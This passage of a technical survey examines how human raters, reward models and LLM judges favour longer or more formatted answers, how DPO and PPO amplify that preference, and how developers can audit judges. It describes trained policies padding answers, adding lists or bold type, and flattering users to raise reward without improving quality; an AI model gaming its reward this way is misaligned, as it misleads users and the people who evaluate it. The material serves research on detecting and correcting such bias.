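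Fleckenstein and colleagues recognize this problem, but they find it implausible that novices are less biased than highly trained raters. They conclude that the experts are at least partly right to give credit for length. That argument is weak because they also cite two earlier comparisons in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' did.

One way to avoid this problem is to set the level of quality in advance instead of asking raters to judge it. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks and told it to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in respects such as precision and completeness. Practicing lawyers compared the documents in pairs and preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs.

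The researchers then had the model regenerate the weaker document in some pairs, so that it was now longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 such pairs. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped it before the change exactly as much as it hurt it afterwards, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

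where L is the part of its advantage that goes with length and Q is the rest. This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage went with length. The estimate is imprecise: the 95% interval for the share that remains without length runs from 6% to 57%.

Yang and colleagues decline to call the effect of length a bias, because a model that has to write more may add useful analysis, and the weaker documents may therefore have improved as they got longer. The researchers no longer depended on raters to define quality, but they couldn't be sure they had changed only the length.

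### What people want from a chatbot's answer

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the number of words from the amount of information. They started from the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. They assume that the judge prefers the answer of higher quality and that quality has two parts:

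quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept an answer. It covers qualities like correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, a statistical measure that does not increase when a text repeats itself. In ordinary answers, information mass rises with the word count.

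One study used GPT-4 both to write answers to 805 everyday instructions and to judge them. Answers pasted three times over, which made them longer without adding information, won fewer than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But when GPT-4 was asked for detailed answers, these beat its ordinary ones, and concise answers did worse. Human judges had the same preferences, choosing the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8% of the time.

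These judges were evidently not just counting words. Repetition is an easy test, though, and the subtler padding in Soumik's experiment swayed two of the five judges. Another problem is that Hu and colleagues define quality as whatever the judge prefers, so extra information the user didn't need still counts as quality if the judge likes it. In one of their examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while the human judges chose a much shorter one. Whether the extra information was relevant depends on the purpose of the answer, which the formula doesn't include.

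People's preference for longer answers varies with the request and the person. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They had an AI judge score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10 so that they could estimate the effect of length with accuracy held fixed. For a user with average tastes, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one won 60% of the time. Raising an answer's accuracy from 7 to 10 had a smaller effect, with a win rate of 57%. On prompts of a kind that favored longer answers, the longer answer won 66% of the time. An estimated 9% of users preferred shorter answers. The accuracy score does not cover completeness, so people may have preferred some longer answers because they were more complete.

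Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar pattern in ratings by 1,396 people, who first reported how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. The survey did not ask about length. Yet of the 12 text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, with each additional standard deviation of length associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The association was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics, and weaker among people who had asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and they may have been right, because the median answer had only 57 words and another sentence could easily add a fact.

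If the best length depends on the request, a correction that removes length from every score should do some harm. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this on human comparisons of answers to open questions. An ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice 62.2% of the time, and its rewards correlated with length at 0.51. Two existing corrections brought the correlation slightly below zero, but they also lowered accuracy, to 59.1% and 57.9%. The researchers' own method scores quality and length separately and learns from the prompt x how much length should count:

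reward = quality score + w(x) · length score.

Its accuracy was 63.2%, with a correlation of −0.02.

The second correction reduced accuracy from 81% to 55% on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and raised it from 36% to 61% where they had chosen the shorter one. The two changes were about the same size, but the reported rates imply that people chose the longer answer in roughly 59% of pairs, so overall accuracy fell.

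The test that seems to show length was a fair cue relies on the labels that are in question. Bu and colleagues call a request "length-sensitive" if the annotator chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" if the annotator chose the shorter one, regardless of how the request is worded. If annotators sometimes chose long answers out of habit, the test treats those choices as correct, and a correction that removes the habit will appear to reduce accuracy.

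The loss of accuracy also varied by dataset. On a set of conversations with a chatbot, both corrections lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, although they removed less of the correlation. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, they lowered it by more than six points, and even the adaptive method was 1.7 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model.

Popularity is the wrong standard for medical advice. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer than the rejected ones, and that preference was negatively associated with the ratings that matter for safety. A developer who wants to know which answer is safe therefore needs a standard that isn't based on people's preferences.

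### A procedure for deciding

A developer can reach a defensible decision about a feature as follows.

1. State the construct for this use in a sentence. "Helpfulness" is too vague to exclude anything. "Whether the solution is correct" is specific enough to exclude most matters of style.
2. Write down what the feature could legitimately signal. Length might mean that an answer covers more of what the person needs to consider. If nobody can think of a legitimate signal, treat the feature as irrelevant.
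3. Find cases in which the feature and the construct come apart. These can be rare in ordinary data. Among the 1,308 essays from which Fleckenstein and colleagues made their selection, only 15 were long with a score of 2, and only 22 were short with a score of 4. Developers will often have to write such cases themselves.
4. Have people judge those cases against the stated construct instead of asking which response they prefer. They need a way to check the construct that does not rely on the feature, such as a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Some disagreement is normal, because people can differ over whether an added detail changes a claim. If they cannot agree on most cases, the construct probably needs a narrower definition.
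5. Record the decision, the reasons for it and the errors that it rules out. For a judge of mathematical proofs, the record might state that repeating the question must never change the verdict, but that supplying a missing step may. A new use requires a new decision.

A feature can predict quality and still be a bad thing to reward. A rater with two minutes per essay may score quite accurately by relying on length. A judge that can assess the content needs that cue less, and a policy trained on the judge's scores can learn to write longer responses without the quality that length usually signals, much as students memorize filler. Rewarding the content that the feature signals is safer. For example, if longer advice is better because it covers more options, the judge should give credit for the options.

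The table applies the procedure to two uses. For open advice, such as whether to move to another city for a job, the construct is how well the answer helps the person decide. For checking a mathematical answer, the construct is whether the solution is correct. The entries are starting points for steps 2 and 3, and people's judgments of the cases could change them.

| Feature | Open advice | Checking a mathematical answer | A case to judge |
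|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Relevant if the extra words cover something the person needs | Irrelevant, unless a necessary step is missing | The same answer with every point restated |
| Lists | Relevant if they make options easier to compare | Irrelevant | The same content as a list and as a paragraph |
| Confident tone | Relevant only as far as the evidence justifies the confidence | Irrelevant | A wrong answer in a firm tone and a correct one in a plain tone |
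| Agreement with the user | Relevant to the person's goals, but not to their factual claims | Irrelevant | A user who proposes a wrong answer |
| Hedging | Relevant if it identifies a real uncertainty | Irrelevant, unless the problem is ambiguous and the hedge states an assumption | A specific warning and one that would fit any question |

The column for mathematics would change if the judge scored a tutor's explanations. Clarity would then be part of the construct, as communication is part of mathematical power. A list that separated the steps could therefore deserve credit.

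For open advice, votes are a poor guide to whether formatting is relevant. In the Arena data, Fradkin and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of bullet points changed the chance of winning by less than one percentage point, with accuracy and length held fixed. A table raised the chance of winning to 54%, but an estimated 42% of users preferred the answer without one. A judge that always rewarded tables would go against those users' preferences. A better test is whether the answer contains something that a table would help the reader compare.

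Tone and hedging need particular care, because voters may give little credit for caution even where the construct requires it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that cautionary phrases had almost no association with ratings. Among Arena users, tentative wording slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar website run by the French government, warns that confident answers may beat cautious ones even when the information is about equally good, and that this is hard to distinguish from a genuine preference. But when someone asks about a persistent headache, the sentence on when to see a doctor may be the most valuable part of the answer. A judge should give credit for that sentence even if voters do not, but not for a general reminder that everyone is different.

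Agreement with the user doesn't make a response correct, but it can look like a fair cue because users are often right. If 80% of the users who propose an answer to a mathematical problem are correct, a judge that approves every response agreeing with them will be right about those responses 80% of the time. But it will also approve every response that repeats a user's mistake. A user who proposes a wrong answer is therefore the case to consider when deciding whether agreement is relevant.

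Features can also occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Longer responses received higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.55 among prompts in which the user claimed authority. The judges may have been responding to length, or the longer responses may have contained more flattery, since praise adds words. Among prompts in which users sought validation, the correlation was −0.16, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. This counts against length as the sole explanation, but the audit did not control for length, so it could not separate the two explanations. Responses in test cases for agreement should therefore be the same length, or people's judgments of them will be ambiguous in the same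 way.

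## How surface features enter reward models and preference losses

When a judge rewards a feature that its developer considers irrelevant, the remedy depends on the cause. Raters may favor the feature, in which case a model that imitates them will favor it too. Raters may instead judge only quality, while the model has trouble assessing quality and uses the feature to predict their choices. The training loss may also depend on the feature regardless of which responses raters prefer. Better instructions for raters would solve the problem only in the first case.

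### Raters who favor the feature

In most preference data, winning responses are longer and more heavily formatted than losing ones. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted surface features in 49,865 human votes from Arena and 169,927 comparisons GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answers to everyday instructions.

| Feature | Human votes: preferred | Human votes: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
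|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Share with a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Share with bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |

These differences don't show that anyone likes formatting, because stronger models may write better answers and also use more lists. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo more directly by taking 200 responses with a given kind of formatting and removing only the formatting. GPT-4 Turbo favored the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers didn't run this test with people. Fradkin and colleagues found that bullet points had almost no effect on Arena votes once they held accuracy and length fixed.

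Surface features may especially influence raters who have no firm opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often form a preference on the spot, based on whatever stands out. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The labels therefore depend a good deal on who gives them, but this result doesn't show that the inconsistent annotators were responding to length or formatting.

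A reward model needs very few biased labels to learn a preference for a format. Zhang and colleagues started with comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 had labeled, and removed every pair that contained the format under study. They then added pairs of the same response with and without the format, and labeled the formatted version as the winner. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 more pairs of the same kind.

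| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough partly because only the format could account for the label in each added pair, and partly because the researchers had removed the format from the rest of the data, so no other pair contradicted the pattern. In ordinary data, lists appear in both preferred and rejected responses, so 500 biased labels would probably have less effect. The experiment is most relevant to formats that are rare in the training data, such as bold type, which appears in only 2–3% of the responses in some preference datasets.

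### Raters who judge only quality

A model can learn to reward length even if no rater has ever considered it. Suppose that the label for each response is exactly its quality, q. Quality and length are standardized, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.5 because better answers tend to be longer. The model cannot measure quality directly. It has a signal

s = q + e,

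where e is random error that has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality or length. Fitting a regression of the form a · s + b · length to the labels by least squares, the usual method, gives weights that satisfy two equations:

2a + 0.5b = 1
0.5a + b = 0.5

In the first equation, 2 is the variance of the signal, 0.5 is its covariance with length and 1 is its covariance with quality. The second equation uses the corresponding values for length. The solution is a = 3/7 (about 0.43) and b = 2/7 (about 0.29).

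Length receives a weight because it contains information about quality that the noisy signal lacks. The signal alone explains 50% of the variance in the labels, while the signal and length together explain 57%. Using length will therefore make the model more accurate on new comparisons of the same kind.

The worse the model is at assessing quality, the more it relies on length.

| Variance of the error | Weight on the quality signal | Weight on length |
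|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

More data of the same kind would not reduce the weight on length, because 0.43 and 0.29 are the weights the model would reach with unlimited data. More careful raters would not reduce it either, since the labels are already perfect. The weight falls if the model gets better at assessing quality, or if the training data includes enough long responses that are no better than short ones. If length and quality were uncorrelated in the data, the weight on length would be zero however noisy the quality signal was.

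The weight on length becomes harmful when someone trains a policy on the scores. Adding a standard deviation of length without improving the response raises the reward by 0.29, about two-thirds of the average gain of 0.43 from improving quality by a standard deviation without adding length. Padding is also much easier to produce than a real improvement.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze the same problem for DPO. They study a simplified policy that scores responses by a weighted sum of features, and they assume that differences in score are small. Take one quality feature and one surface feature, and scale both so that the differences between paired responses have a mean square of 1. Their solution then becomes

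weight on the surface feature = (2/β) · (m_s − ρ · m_q) / (1 − ρ²).

Here m_q and m_s are the average differences in quality and in the surface feature between preferred and rejected responses (preferred minus rejected), and ρ measures how strongly the two differences are correlated.

If raters choose purely on quality and the model measures it exactly, preferred responses are longer only to the extent that better responses tend to be longer. In that case m_s equals ρ · m_q, provided the relationship is linear, and the weight is zero. If raters also favor length itself, m_s rises and the weight becomes positive. If the model's measure of quality is noisy, ρ · m_q falls instead (by half in the regression example), which also makes the weight positive.

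Moya and colleagues conclude that a reward model will generally give weight to a surface feature if preferred responses tend to have more of it or if it correlates with quality. This is slightly too strong, because the two effects cancel when the model measures quality exactly. No real reward model does, so their conclusion holds in practice. They also show that if the correlation changes after training, the resulting loss of performance persists even with unlimited data.

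In one experiment, researchers had a language model choose between hotels whose value depended on price, distance and rating. In the training data, irrelevant facts such as lobby size and number of employees correlated with that value. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant facts no longer predicted value, and to 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation.

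### Training on ties

The analysis also suggests a remedy, which Moya and colleagues call tie training. A tie is a pair of options with equal or nearly equal value that differ as much as possible in irrelevant respects. They randomly label one option the winner and add the pair to the ordinary training data. Since the irrelevant features don't predict the random labels, a model that relies on those features has a higher loss. The training objective stays the same.

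The regression example gives the same weights when the model learns from differences between paired responses instead of single scores. If half the pairs are ties whose lengths differ as much as those of ordinary pairs, and the quality signal is the same for both responses in a tie, the weight on length falls from 0.29 to 0.13 and the weight on the quality signal rises from 0.43 to 0.47.

In the hotel experiment, ties left accuracy on familiar data at 92%, but raised it from 74% to 83% where the correlation was absent and from 64% to 87% where it was reversed. The experiment was an easy case because the researchers had invented the hotels and knew which facts were irrelevant, so they could construct ties at will. For ordinary text, someone has to write two responses that differ in length but not in quality, and Yang and colleagues had difficulty doing this when they tried to lengthen legal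 documents.

Some ties also contribute little to training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that the training signal from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's rewards for the two responses. If m is 0, the tie has no effect because the model already scores the responses equally. At m = 1 the signal is 46% of its maximum, and at m = 4 it is 96%. They therefore recommend training an ordinary model first and then choosing the ties on which its rewards differ most. Ties chosen this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection did.

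### A loss that adds up tokens

Even with unbiased labels, DPO has a property that can make length matter. A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The implied reward for a response of T tokens is therefore

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = β · Σ log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)] = β · T · d,

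where y_<t stands for the tokens before token t, the sum runs over all T tokens, and d is the average log-ratio per token.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made every token in two responses 5% more likely, so d = ln 1.05 = 0.049. A 100-token response then has an implied reward of 0.49, and a 300-token response has an implied reward of 1.46. The gap of nearly one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people will prefer the longer response, although training raised the probability of every token by the same proportion.

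However, adding tokens magnifies a negative reward as well as a positive one. If training had made every token 5% less likely, the longer response would have the lower reward, at −1.54 against −0.51.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this makes DPO models verbose beyond anything in the labels. In their account, DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is the longer one and underestimates it when the preferred response is the shorter one, so it learns more from pairs in which the longer response won. The size of each training step is governed by

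β · σ(−Δ) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)],

where Δ is the lead in implied reward and ∇ log π is the direction in which the model must change to make a response more likely. A preferred response of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms to this direction, and one of 100 tokens contributes only 100. At the start of training Δ is zero for every pair, so long responses do tend to push harder.

But σ(−Δ) counteracts this as training proceeds. It falls from 0.50 when Δ is 0 to 0.27 when Δ is 1, so a pair counts for less as the preferred response's lead grows. Long rejected responses also have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. If preferred and rejected responses were equally long on average, much of the effect should cancel. The loss is therefore more likely to magnify a length imbalance in the data than to create a preference for length by itself.

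To show the effect, Lu and colleagues used two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other, and the implied rewards differed as they had predicted. This is weak evidence about the loss, because length predicted every label in both sets, so any training method would have learned to use it. They then changed the loss to compare equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, and the model's answers became shorter. But a correction against length would shorten answers whether or not the original loss had made them long. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives its own proof that DPO is sensitive to length and shortens answers by 10–40% with a modified loss, but the same objection applies to that reduction.

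The preference for longer responses can be strong. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that when a trained model's implicit reward was used to label new pairs of responses, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. In UltraFeedback, the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses were almost equal. The paper attributes the difference to human annotators who favor long answers, but summing the reward over tokens could also have contributed.

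Some developers avoid this problem by averaging the log-ratios instead of adding them, as with the language model *Limite 1B* (2026). An ordinary reward model doesn't have the problem because it gives the whole response a single score.

### Reward models compared with people

Comparing a reward model's preferences with people's can help show where a preference came from. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. Because rewriting can also change other things, they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four reward models, all trained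 on the Skywork collection of preference data, and three proprietary AI judges.

The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. On average, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

The features seem to have different origins. Reward models and people favored lists to about the same degree. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, so the reward models may have learned the preference from them. Annotators favored jargon only slightly in the training data, at 54.4%, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the test pairs for jargon.

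Copying from the training data is an even less likely explanation for the preference for vagueness. The reward models favored vague answers much more than people did, although vagueness was related to human choices in about the same way in the training data as in the test. The models may favor vague answers because these mention more points, and a model that evaluates content poorly may use breadth as a sign of quality. The study did not test this.

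The disagreement figures probably make the models look worse than they are. People could call a pair a tie, but the calculation counts any pair without a majority for the exaggerated version as a vote against it. If people considered the two responses in every pair equally good, a reward model that chose at random would be counted as disagreeing with them half the time. Some rewrites also changed the content. In the length example, about exercise, the longer answer mentions 30 minutes of daily jogging or cycling and lower cortisol levels, and the shorter one mentions neither. Ties cannot explain all the results, though. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

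Reward models can also learn cues that nobody would think to look for. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each of two datasets. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. If the model gives the response the human chose a probability of 0.9 when it has trained on that comparison and 0.4 when it has not, the difference of 0.5 measures how much it memorized the comparison.

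One dataset, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models. Apart from how strongly the annotator preferred one response, the best predictor of memorization was which models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to recognize the style of popular models and had to memorize the cases in which a popular model lost. Like length in the regression example, a popular model's style often accompanies a better answer without making it better. In the other dataset, a single model had written all the responses to each prompt, so this cue was not available. Memorization there was linked to a group of annotators recruited in a second wave.

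Length mattered more on comparisons that the reward models had not trained on. During training, the models had memorized many of the exceptions in which the shorter response won, but on new pairs they favored the longer one. Accuracy on the training data can therefore hide how much a reward model depends on length. These findings are associations, and the estimate for each comparison is rough because only five runs left it out. But a partial repeat with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

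### How optimization amplifies a small preference

A trained policy can show a feature far more strongly than its training data does. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on conversations with an AI assistant and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the conversations, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and many answers fell well outside the usual range of lengths.

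The reason is that fitting preferences and optimizing a policy are different tasks. A reward model only has to put the responses in the data in the right order, and a small bonus for length affects only close decisions. The policy can write any response it likes, including ones unlike anything that people compared. As described earlier, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r / β). Suppose that possible responses differ only in length, that the reference model's lengths follow a bell curve, and that each standard deviation of length earns a reward of w. The average length then rises by

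w / β standard deviations.

With the weight of 0.29 from the regression example and β at 0.1, the shift in length is 2.9 standard deviations. Only about one in 500 of the reference model's responses would be that long. Halving β to 0.05 doubles the shift. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but Park and colleagues also found that policies with a smaller β wrote longer answers.

At lengths rare in the training data, nothing guarantees that longer responses are better. A test on comparisons like those in the training data may not reveal the problem. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which cites Park and colleagues, DPO's implied reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data like that used for training, but substantially on responses the trained policy writes.

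A policy can move further from the reference model without producing longer answers. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty, some policies moved further from the reference model than an ordinary DPO policy with β = 0.5, yet their answers were about as long.

In *A Long Way to Go*, the best-known study of amplification in reinforcement learning, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on three preference datasets with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, and Stack uses votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses under different instructions, and those instructions determined the preferred response.

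| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The first two rows show that amplification can begin in the reward model. On WebGPT, choosing the longer response would match the human label only 55.7% of the time, but reward and length correlated at 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. The reward model also had low confidence on most of its training pairs. When its confidence was high, it usually scored the longer response higher, including in most of its high-confidence errors, as one would expect of a model that assesses quality poorly.

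They then removed pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. The correlation fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but only to 0.62 on RLCD, so the length imbalance between preferred and rejected responses did not fully explain it. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and on WebGPT it fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

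For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. The average difference is the part of the reward gain that a change in length cannot explain. On WebGPT it was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82. This figure is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. In a run with a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the part not explained by length was 15% of the gain, so length still accounted for most of it.

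A second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that considered only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The target was somewhat longer than the starting model's average answer. In comparisons with the starting model, a panel of simulated annotators preferred the policies trained on this formula 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained with real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of their comparisons. The learned rewards therefore added almost nothing that these annotators could detect beyond the effect of a target length.

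On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a longer average, 141 tokens, but these answers won only 48% of the time, so the annotators were not simply counting words. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Rewarding length may therefore have improved the content of answers that were initially too short. The experiment used small models from 2023, and a stronger reward model should give a policy more to learn.

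Amplification also depends on whether the policy learns from its own latest responses. Zhang and colleagues trained policies in three ways, using one of their reward models with injected biases toward lists and bold type. In the offline version, they used DPO to train the policy on responses that the starting model wrote and the reward model ranked. In the iterative version, they split the 60,000 prompts into three rounds, and the current policy wrote new responses for each round. In the third version, they used PPO, which learns from new responses throughout training.

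After one round of 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after 60,000. By the end, both the iterative and the PPO policies used more than the offline policy. In each round, the reward model scores responses that are more heavily formatted than before, and the highest-scoring ones become the examples for the next round. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, so formatting increases faster than quality improves. In a separate offline experiment, even the reward model with no injected pairs produced a policy that used more bold type and lists than the model it started from.

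## Measuring how far a judge relies on surface features

Training can turn a slight preference for length into answers twice as long, so developers should look for such preferences before they train a policy on a judge's scores. An audit can take four steps:

1. Correlate the judge's scores with the feature.
2. Train a baseline that sees only surface features, and count how many of the validation labels it matches.
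3. Show the judge pairs of responses in which only the feature changes.
4. Show the judge pairs in which only the construct changes.

Steps 1 and 2 use existing data and can reveal a possible problem. Steps 3 and 4 need new responses, but they test which features affect the judge's decisions.

### Step 1: correlate scores with the feature

Auditors should calculate the correlation between a surface feature and the judge's scores twice, once across all responses and once within prompts. If a reward model scores two answers to a trivia question and two travel plans, the first calculation uses all four responses together, while the second compares the trivia answers only with each other and the travel plans only with each other.

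| Response | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia answer A | 50 | 1.0 |
| Trivia answer B | 100 | 0.8 |
| Travel plan A | 400 | 3.0 |
| Travel plan B | 450 | 2.8 |

Across all four responses, length and reward correlate at 0.97, yet for each prompt the shorter response has the higher reward. The pooled correlation comes entirely from the difference between the prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average reward before correlating gives the within-prompt correlation. This figure is the relevant one for a judge that chooses among responses to the same prompt. The pooled figure matters when people compare scores across prompts, for example against a single pass mark.

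As with essay scores, neither correlation can separate the effect of length from that of the content that comes with it. A judge that relies on length can still show a low correlation if the responses were similar in length, or if it favors long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and found almost no verbosity bias. The chatbot answers and human votes came from the MT-Bench benchmark, and each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers recommend that people who validate judges with standard pairwise prompts stop giving verbosity bias prominence. They also warn that the result may not hold in other settings, because they used a single prompt template and suppressed the models' reasoning where they could.

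The correlations are also suspiciously small, which is another reason for caution. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of a correlation from chance alone is about 1/√2391, or 0.02. Yet all 21 results lie within 0.011 of zero, and most lie within 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so the results are not independent and a single coincidence could explain them all. But better answers are often longer, so even a judge with no length bias would show a positive correlation. A mistake in combining the two orders could also produce this pattern. If the length difference keeps its sign when the answers swap places, a real preference for length cancels out almost completely. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would settle the question.

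### Step 2: predict the labels from surface features

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels. If a surface-only baseline also matches many of those labels, as the length-only scorer did with school essays, the judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that it can assess quality.

Chen and colleagues tried three such baselines on public label sets. One used only the length of each response, another used counts of ten features, such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters. They trained each baseline on part of a set and tested it on the rest. Guessing would match 50% of the labels.

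| Label set | Where the labels come from | Labels the best baseline matched |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the designers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the designers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the designers built each pair | 54.7% |

This range, 55–67%, covers four public sets. The paper gives it for five, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings instead of pairs. On another set, where the label depended entirely on how a model had generated the response, a baseline matched 99.6% of the labels.

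RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, shows that a control for length can reverse the length cue instead of removing it. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers required preferred responses to be no longer than rejected ones. The control cannot have covered every pair, because the preferred response is still longer in 40.3% of them, but choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. A reward model overcorrected for length would therefore score better on RewardBench than it should. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on the benchmark as close to saturation and warns that it favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. RewardBench 2, its successor, is harder. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,865 samples in which the model must usually pick the best of four responses.

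Chen and colleagues also argue that label sets can look sound when the baseline is given one response at a time, and that the problem appears only when it is given both. Their evidence is weaker than it seems. For MT-Bench, they compare a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 for single responses with an uncorrected agreement of 67.4% for pairs. With the same correction, the figure for pairs is 0.35. For RewardBench, the corrected agreement is lower for pairs (0.25) than for single responses (0.30).

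Chen and colleagues reconcile their results with the audit of 21 judges by pointing out that the baselines describe the labels, while the audit describes the judges. A successful baseline doesn't show that the labels are wrong or that any judge uses the same features.

Some arithmetic shows how both can hold. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human votes and the best baseline matched 67.4%. Ignoring differences in how the two studies handled ties, Gemini and the baseline must give the same verdict on at least

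84.9 + 67.4 − 100 = 52.3%

of the pairs. That is barely above chance, so a judge could match the votes this well while hardly relying on surface features. If Gemini's mistakes had nothing to do with surface features, the overlap would be about 62%. Even then, the overlap might come from punctuation or wording and not from length.

Developers can learn more from this step by splitting the judge's results according to whether the baseline was right. Suppose that a baseline matches 67% of the labels, and that a judge is right on 90% of the pairs the baseline gets right and 44% of the pairs it gets wrong. The judge's overall accuracy is 75%, which is above the baseline's, but it does worse than chance when surface features point to the wrong response.

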